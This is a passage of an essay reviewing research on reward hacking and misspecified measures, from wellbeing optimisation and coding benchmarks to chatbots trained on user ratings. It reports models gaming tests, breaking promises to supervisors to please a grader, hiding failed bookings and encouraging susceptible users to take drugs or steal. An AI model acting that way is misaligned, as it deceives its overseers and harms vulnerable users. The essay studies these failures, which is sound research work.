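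Ruan and colleagues are more cautious about training. They want companies and governments to judge AI by what they call return on flourishing, which compares how much a system improves people's lives with what it cost. But they have not yet tried this measure in the field, and they offer it "not as a ready-made universal reward function".

A machine could also go wrong in the way it combines people's scores. Aliman and Kester imagine telling a machine to make everyone flourish, using a sensible definition of flourishing. The machine secretly kills people until the few who remain are all doing well. Hibbard gave much the same warning about averages in 2001. Aliman and Kester trace the failure to scoring only the final state. They propose that people judge the whole course of events, including what the machine did to reach that state, by the standards people hold while designing it. Almost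 everyone would then give the machine's plan a very low score.

### How good the definition has to be

A measure doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose that U, the machine's score, and V, the true value to people, are on the same scale and never differ by more than some amount ε for any option the machine can choose. Let a be the option it picks and b the one that is really best. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

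The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the machine picked a over b. So its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best available. If treating depression is the best option and is worth 20, and the measure is never wrong by more than 4, the machine will choose something worth at least 12.

Designers might meet this standard for a weak optimiser, such as a system that chooses among a few approved treatments or among ordinary replies to a worried user. Its options are limited and people can inspect them, so it could still choose sensibly using a fairly inaccurate measure, such as a mixture of mood and life-satisfaction reports collected over a year or so and checked against people's health. The designers wouldn't have to settle the philosophical argument first. Treating depression usually makes people feel better, is something they want for their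 lives, and helps with most of the things on anyone's list of what makes a life good, while heroin usually fails on all three counts.

A strong optimiser can reach many more options, and the limit on the error has to hold for all of them. Heroin scores 50 but has a true value of −40, an error of 90. As at the railway junction, this one option is enough to make the guarantee useless. A sufficiently capable machine could also change people's expectations, interfere with the survey, or build drugs or experience machines that don't exist yet.

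The philosophical dispute about wellbeing also starts to matter at this point. Hedonists and objective list theorists mostly agree about depression and heroin, but they disagree about a drug that gives people safe and permanent bliss. Hedonists think it close to the best thing that could happen to a person, while objective list theorists think a life spent on it would be wasted. No measure of wellbeing can be roughly right by both standards, so designers can't say how large a measure's error is until they decide which theory is correct. They wouldn't have to make that decision for a weak machine, because it couldn't make the drug.

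Designers who don't want to choose between theories of wellbeing could require a plan to do well on all of them. It would have to leave people feeling better over their whole lives, fit what they want those lives to be like, and do no serious damage to anything on a reasonable list of what makes a life good. This rule excludes heroin, Parfit's drug and permanent bliss for anyone who doesn't want it, but allows treatment for depression. It would also reject some plans that a correct theory would recommend, though that may be acceptable. But the rule is only as reliable as the evidence for each part. Nozick's machine would pass every test if the designers relied on what the people inside it said about their lives.

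## Whether more capable systems exploit flawed measures more

Researchers have tested whether flawed measures do more harm as machines become more capable. They gave flawed scores to increasingly capable learning systems and checked whether the results improved. Hardly any of these tests involve happiness, but most have a score that the system tries to raise, corresponding to the measure U, and a separate score for what the designers wanted, corresponding to the true value V.

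If the heroin argument is right, the gap between U and V will grow as the system improves, and V itself will eventually fall.

### Larger networks in traffic and medicine

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine, the true reward fell as the networks grew, usually while the flawed reward rose. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly at a particular network size.

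In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that are trying to join a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars join, which slows the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stop them before they can join. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway, and everyone drives at 90 km/h if one more car joins. If that car stops instead, the other 20 can drive at 100 km/h and the average speed of all 21 rises to about 95 km/h, but the stopped car never finishes its journey.

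Someone testing larger and larger networks would have seen little wrong until the sudden change. Pan and colleagues tried to catch such changes automatically by comparing each new agent with one that people already trusted. Every detector they tried did little better than chance on at least one task. In most of the cases they checked, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated even for agents that exploited the difference, so the correlation didn't help much either.

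Some of the five failures depend on how the researchers defined the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks did more to prevent dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because their true reward measured the patient's total costs. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the larger network. In the COVID simulation, the larger network brought in restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see the danger. These cases look more like disagreements about priorities than like an AI choosing heroin to maximise happiness.

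The Atari game is a counterexample. Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and did better on both rewards.

### Searching harder with the same judge

A system can also become more capable by searching harder, without getting larger. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model's answers are optimised more and more strongly for a high score from a reward model. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the team used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) instead and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to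 predict which of two answers the large model would score higher.

When the team selected answers using a smaller model, the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, in which the reward model picks the best of N answers, they found that the true score follows

true score = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's ordinary ones. The number α sets how quickly selection raises the true score at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The true score peaks when d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

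| Answers to choose from (N) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the formula is slightly different but the true score again rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues point out that the true score would keep rising if all the reward models' errors were of the benign, bell-curve kind, so the fall shows that some were not.

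The team also compared language models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model. The larger one gave better answers before selection and improved less with it. But the true score peaked at almost the same d for both, and the reward model overrated their answers by almost the same amount. In this experiment, using a larger model did not lead to more exploitation, although searching harder did.

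Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to higher true scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers should optimise against a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons.

### Stronger models on long programming tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 tasks. The shortest needed about 1,500 lines of code, and the longest, an operating system kernel, needed about 110,000. The agents could see a description of the finished program and a set of tests that each checked one feature. A second, hidden set of tests combined the features, as real users would. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping results, while a hidden test might require both at once.

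A program that met the description would pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the difference between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests was smaller for models that did better on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, but even the strongest models had a gap. The gap was also larger on longer tasks. Its 90th percentile, the size exceeded in only a tenth of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those of over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

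The smaller gap between visible and hidden test scores in stronger models does not necessarily contradict the results from traffic and medicine, because the gap includes honest failures as well as exploitation. Suppose a weak model and a strong one both pass 98% of the visible tests, while the weak one passes 60% of the hidden tests and the strong one 85%. Their gaps are 38 and 13 points, but the weak model may have tried to write a working database and been unable to make the parts fit together. Zhao and colleagues did also find clear exploitation, including a program that had memorised the inputs to the visible tests.

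The visible tests also have a maximum score, so a strong model that can pass them all with an honest program can't score higher by cheating. In the invented heroin example, by contrast, the drug scores 50 and the best honest option scores 20. Stronger models might do much worse on a programming task where cheating scored higher than any honest program.

More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became more severe. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, suggests that the quality of the reward matters at least as much as the strength of the model. Hacking became less common in larger models when the reward was improved, falling to 11.9% in one with 32 billion parameters, but it persisted at that size when the reward was poor.

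### What reinforcement learning adds

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, looked for exploitation directly by recording how 13 models used files and tools during multi-step tasks. Each task had an honest solution and some shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. The models exploited shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases.

Two of the models, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek, share the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, later trained mainly on example answers, had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was later trained with reinforcement learning. Both models probably learned much the same facts about the world from their initial training, so the difference more likely comes from their later training. But that training differed in several ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

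Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only when they can find an honest solution. Closing off the shortcuts reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without making the models less successful at the tasks.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns before it starts to cheat. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems, with an automatic test that could be fooled. At intervals, they showed each model a program and asked whether it was correct, whether the test would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. They call the combined ability to answer these questions PRIME.

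In the main experiment, which used a 14-billion-parameter model, these abilities appeared in that order, after about 27, 47 and 103 training steps. Frequent cheating began at about step 164. The model's score on the flawed test rose to 0.86, while its score on a complete test rose to 0.49 at around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. This is the pattern the heroin argument predicts, including an early period in which both scores improve. Confusion about the task doesn't fully explain the cheating, because when the model considered programs that passed the test without solving the problem, it acknowledged that they were wrong 11% of the time at step 40 and 74% at step 200.

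Beigi and colleagues also repeated the training with models of different sizes. In the table, "grasp of the test" is the proportion of these deceptive programs for which the model showed all three abilities.

| Parameters | Grasp of the test | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

The smallest model seems to have been too weak to understand the test well enough to cheat, much as the machine in the fable couldn't choose heroin before it had read about it. But understanding a test doesn't guarantee that a model will exploit it. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 understood the test best in this comparison, scoring 0.82, but its cheating rate was only 0.48.

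When Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed test with the complete one partway through training, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's knowledge of the flawed test hardly changed. When they brought the flawed test back, frequent cheating returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 originally. Likewise, correcting a machine's measure of happiness could stop it from handing out heroin, but the machine could still predict the drug's effects.

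### Exploitation from too little search

Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to exploit a flawed measure because the model searches too little. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned small grid puzzles from 2017 into text games for language models. Each model could see one score, while a hidden score measured how well it did what the designers wanted.

In a boat-race puzzle, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also earn points by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. Without any special training, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did this and averaged about 9 on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger reasoning model, completed laps and did better on both scores, averaging 24 and 48.

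Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. All of them ended up going back and forth. The two largest reached a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0, although completing laps could have earned a visible score of roughly 50. They had found a behaviour that earned points immediately and never discovered a better one. A more thorough search would have raised both scores, whereas in the heroin story a more thorough search leads to the harmful option.

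In another puzzle, a short route carries a penalty only when a supervisor is watching. In two of its three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the visible score and 10 on the hidden one. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one. The larger model behaved better by the designers' standards, but the gap between the two scores stayed at about 15.

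Qwen3-235B-Thinking also seemed willing to be switched off in a third puzzle, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown square for an object to collect. This good behaviour depended on a misunderstanding, so a model that understood the puzzle better might not have behaved this way.

### Siding with the grader

Comparing different models can't easily show what reinforcement learning does, because the models differ in many other ways. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

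The researchers wanted to know whether the model was following its developers' wishes or trying to score well with its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. These usually lead to the same behaviour, so to separate them the team trained two copies of each version on invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences.

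In one test, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one.

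The team found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or of OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was weaker on some tests, and all the results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Even so, this is better evidence about reinforcement learning than the DeepSeek comparison, because the versions came from the same run.

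### Why the results disagree

These studies use "capability" to mean different things. In the fable, the machine learns more about people while its measure and its way of choosing stay the same. Gao and colleagues changed how hard the system searched, and Højmark and colleagues compared different amounts of reinforcement learning. The models in the SpecBench comparison differ in knowledge, skill and training. A newer model may have had more training against cheating, so a low exploit rate doesn't show that greater capability made it cheat less.

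Skill can make cheating less necessary, since a model that can write a working operating system has less need to fake one. But people also give better models longer and harder jobs, and both Zhao and Thaman found more signs of exploitation as tasks became more demanding. A new model could therefore cheat less than its predecessor on the same tasks but just as much in actual use. Even in tests, newer models don't always cheat less. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation in which the independent tester METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

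Reviews of this research reach different conclusions. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. They reason that a score compresses many human aims into one number, so a sound proof and a convincing fake may receive the same score, and stronger optimisation then finds whichever is easier to produce. This may well explain why models exploit flawed scores, but it doesn't establish that smarter models always do so more, because a sufficiently skilled model may find the sound proof easier to produce.

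Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, are more cautious after reviewing 373 studies. They see a common pattern, in which optimisation exposes a mismatch between a measure and its target, but they don't claim that all the failures share one settled cause. They treat METR's reports of cheating by leading models as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of how common cheating is. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged the quality of studies on systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible" because it came from two studies that found low rates in artificial conditions. That rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and it leaves out most results from 2026.

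The experiments don't establish that larger models generally exploit flawed measures more. There is stronger evidence that harder search and more reinforcement learning can increase exploitation, because some of the experiments on these changed only one thing at a time.

### How closely the tests resemble the heroin step

Only one of these experiments, which trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, has much to do with people's feelings. Most of them concern code, where a hidden test can show within minutes that a program doesn't work. Nobody can check that quickly whether a drug has improved someone's life. A program that fools a test doesn't do what the test was meant to detect, whereas heroin does produce pleasure. The motorway example is closer to the heroin case, because stopping the cars really does raise the average speed.

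Few of the tests change only what a system knows. In one COVID simulation, Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections. The agent's score on the flawed reward showed no clear change, and its score on the true reward fell slightly. This is some evidence that better information can make results worse under a flawed measure. But the effect was small, and the agent didn't discover a new kind of action, unlike the machine when it reads about heroin.

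The o3 experiment is closer to the encyclopedia, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour by giving it documents to learn from. Learning that the grader rewards finishing tasks hardly changed how often the late version broke its promise, which it already did most of the time. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the same version far more honest. The effect of new knowledge therefore depended on what it implied about the score. Unlike the machine in the fable, however, the model was learning about its score rather than about people.

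### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test this directly by keeping one measure fixed and varying a system's knowledge of people separately from the amount of optimisation. They could invent a drug, so that it would not be in any model's training data, and simulate patients who could take it. The measure might be a patient's total mood over 30 days.

They would then train three copies of the same model on equal amounts of new text. The first copy's text would cover something unrelated, such as geology. The second's would cover only the pleasure the drug gives. The third's would cover the pleasure, the addiction and what happens to people's lives over the following years. A short exam would confirm what each copy had learned.

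Each version would propose plans for a patient, predict the patient's mood under each and carry out the plan with the best predicted mood. The researchers could have each version propose 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 plans, which would give 12 combinations of knowledge and search. They would judge the results by a score that no version used to choose a plan, such as the patient's health, relationships and own view of their life two years later.

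If Yudkowsky is right, the two versions that know about the drug should do worse than the one that read about geology, at least when they compare many plans. Reading about addiction should help only to the extent that addiction lowers the patient's mood within the 30 days. If Hibbard is right, the version with the fullest knowledge should avoid the drug once the measure covers a long enough period. To check this, the researchers would need to repeat the test with mood measured over two years.

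Researchers could also train the system with reinforcement learning on the same measure instead of having it choose among plans. If the fully informed version avoided the drug at first but began to recommend it as training continued, while still describing the addiction accurately, the training would have changed how it used its knowledge, and the knowledge itself would not have been the problem.

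## Whether training on people's approval leads to harmful ways of pleasing them

Chatbot companies already collect a measure much like the one in the fable. Users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which shows roughly whether it pleased them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated ratings of this kind. Some of the models ended up telling people with drug addictions to take drugs, an unusually close match to the heroin story.

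### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, it talked to simulated users, and another language model rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The team treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model to give more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeated this with each updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

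They did this in four settings.

| Setting | The situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user feels tempted by something such as drugs, gambling or theft, and wants approval | Encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Pretend the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
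| Politics | A user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings, so the model couldn't do well by memorising a few of them. In the therapy and booking settings, it almost always behaved properly before training, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them to pay for tickets. The trained model called this plan clever, told her she was only borrowing, and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

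### Singling out the people who reward it

In these first experiments, every therapy user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since many people in therapy would rather hear a difficult truth, so they divided the users into two groups. In conversations about overspending, for example, susceptible users wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending, and the rest wanted it to tell them to stop. The model also saw notes that described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

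Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating everyone else properly. In the team's example, a man had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared that exhaustion would cost him his job. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, a model trained with 10% susceptible users told him he needed a small hit to get through the week. The same model suggested exercise or meditation when the notes described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family.

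An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 are susceptible, and they rate encouragement at 9 and sensible advice at 4. The other 980 rate encouragement at 2 and sensible advice at 8.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 8.02 |

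A model that can't tell users apart scores best by giving everyone sensible advice. Once it can tell them apart, it scores slightly higher by harming 20 of them. The measure hasn't changed, but new information has made a harmful option score best, much as the encyclopedia article does in the fable. Here, though, the information is about which users will reward the model rather than what a drug does.

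With these numbers, encouragement gains 5 points if the user is susceptible and loses 6 if not, so it scores better on average whenever the model's estimated probability that the user is susceptible is above about 55%.

Williams and colleagues also tested how the model recognised susceptible users. In one version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to judge people from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. In another version, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit this difference even faster than it had learned to exploit gullibility. The team suggests that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful. The result also shows that the model could use any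 clue that predicted a good rating, without understanding why some people are easily led.

This kind of harm is hard to notice in an average. Existing tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users to win their approval) often gave the models much the same scores as before training. When only 2% of therapy users had been susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. At that rate, a company that read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect only two with susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

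### Safety data and filters

The team tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

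They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. They tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This closely resembles Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy, and it happened even though the team had told the filter to treat hiding an error as deception. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce such conversations, apparently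 by generalising from the borderline ones that remained.

Harmful behaviour also increased substantially when Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, which had 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They spent less effort finding good training settings for these models than for the original small model, so the comparison can't show whether larger models learn to exploit people more readily.

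### The reasons the model gave

The researchers prompted a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before each reply and to keep questioning why it had chosen its goal. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. For the exhausted man, it said that methamphetamine was the only way he could keep his job. In rare cases, the reasoning included no such justification and described exploiting a user's vulnerabilities to keep control over them.

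One test made the excuse as hard to use as possible. According to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that the user would die in terrible pain if he took methamphetamine, and he had always opposed taking it. The model advised him against it in only one of 20 replies. In one of the others, it reversed the facts in its reasoning, claiming the doctors had said he would die without the drug.

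When asked whether recommending drugs is ever excusable, the same model answered that it never is. Training on approval had changed how the model treated particular people but had not removed this general knowledge. This partly supports Bensinger's point that a machine can know what people want and still not act on it. It is weaker evidence about what the model was trying to do, because the team had to use extreme instructions to get detailed reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Williams and colleagues think the model may have absorbed the justifications it gave to users, and they compare the result to motivated reasoning in people.

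### What simulated users can show

The biggest limitation is that the people were simulated. The susceptible users rewarded encouragement because the researchers had instructed the rating model to behave that way. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would do the same. This seems plausible, but the experiment couldn't measure how large that minority is or how highly its members would rate a chatbot that encouraged a relapse.

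Some of the settings were also artificial. In the advice setting, users who did something harmful had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The team admits this is unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and the rating model's instructions said that users disliked errors.

The training method was simple too. The model found new behaviour only through random variation in its replies, and most conversations lasted one or two turns. The team also tried training over as many as ten turns, which might have rewarded slower forms of manipulation, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their results can't confirm this.

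Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to convince paid raters that wrong answers were right. The stakes were lower, but the raters were also harder to exploit individually because the models had no information about them.

### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened by accident when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version praised users extravagantly and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

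On 29 April, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, it explained in more detail that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy.

The update had done well in automatic evaluations, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model, which was close to what the new reward had trained the model to achieve.

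Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics looked good.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation could give that training on approval can make a widely used chatbot worse. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The company also did not report anything like the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

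In 2024, Williams and colleagues noted that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They thought this training could have contributed, but a few cases can't establish that it did.

Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming, and again when it became cold. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating. Others, including people coping with trauma or isolation, looked for affirmation and said it helped them. By a rough keyword count, about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction to the chatbot's validation. People who post on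 a forum aren't typical users, but these accounts make it more plausible that some people would reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

### How flattery affects people's judgement

Experiments with people can show whether the replies they like are good for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared how often 11 leading models and people approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's members had judged every author to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the author 51% of the time on average.

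The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions, and half to one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

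People also rated the endorsing version's answers about half a point higher and were more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by asking users would therefore choose the one that left them less willing to apologise. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to how likely people said they were to use the AI again, and the researchers did not track whether they did.

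Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing AI with a disapproving one. They didn't include a neutral AI because their participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving AI making people more self-critical. A later experiment with 1,099 people, by a team that included some of the same researchers, found that, compared with a neutral AI, one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side. These outcomes differ slightly from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the results suggest that flattery alone may do less harm than the first comparison implies.

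### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

That later experiment comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which mainly examined the effects of using such a system repeatedly. The main experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 American adults. Most had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group had none. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm.

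People in the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood by the AI and became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real social interactions, rating them 5.51 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small.

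The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt no less understood by them, and showed no loss of intellectual humility. Its members felt better than the neutral group just after their conversations, but their general emotional wellbeing was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to examine social satisfaction only as an exploratory question, so the social satisfaction result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

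In a separate test, 500 people had a short conversation with each version without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Companies increasingly let users choose a chatbot's style, which may therefore lead many users back to flattery.

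The researchers in both projects used instructions to make their models sycophantic. Their experiments show that people like flattery and that it can affect them badly, but they don't test whether training on approval produces flattery. The evidence for that comes from the GPT-4o update and the simulated ratings.

### Following advice without feeling better

A chatbot's bad advice can do much harm only if people follow it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies.

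More than 60% of people followed advice with serious consequences, about the same share as followed trivial advice. But at the end, the wellbeing of people given advice was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation it was slightly worse, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem.

This doesn't show that AI advice is useless. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so Luettgau and colleagues couldn't compare advice with no conversation. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice. The researchers' filter checked every reply before the participant saw it and blocked the few harmful ones, which would otherwise have reached 22 people.

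One result favours Hibbard's side of the argument, because personal information about people made a chatbot a little more useful to them. When GPT-4o had details such as participants' answers to questionnaires, 77.7% of them followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and their wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher. In the simulated therapy sessions, however, notes about users helped a model to choose whom to harm. The obvious difference is that Williams and colleagues had trained their model to raise those users' ratings, while Luettgau and colleagues had only told theirs to give advice.

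### How close this comes to heroin

A thumbs-up is much like the measure in the fable because it records what someone thinks just after reading a reply, so it misses any addiction that develops later. But a reply earns a thumbs-up by being what the user wanted to hear, whereas heroin would produce pleasure even in someone who had asked not to have it.

The way the harmful behaviour was found is much less like the fable. The machine in the fable predicts what each action would do and picks the best, whereas Llama produced slightly different replies and training reinforced the ones with high ratings. The therapy users had also brought up the drugs or the theft themselves, so the model only had to agree. The results show that harmful behaviour can emerge without planning, so avoiding machines that plan wouldn't be enough to prevent it. They don't show a system using psychology to work out a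 new way of pleasing people.

The model's general knowledge also stayed much the same. It could have described the dangers of methamphetamine before training began, and training taught it which people would reward it for ignoring those dangers. In the fable, by contrast, the machine tries to raise its score from the start and lacks only the information about heroin.

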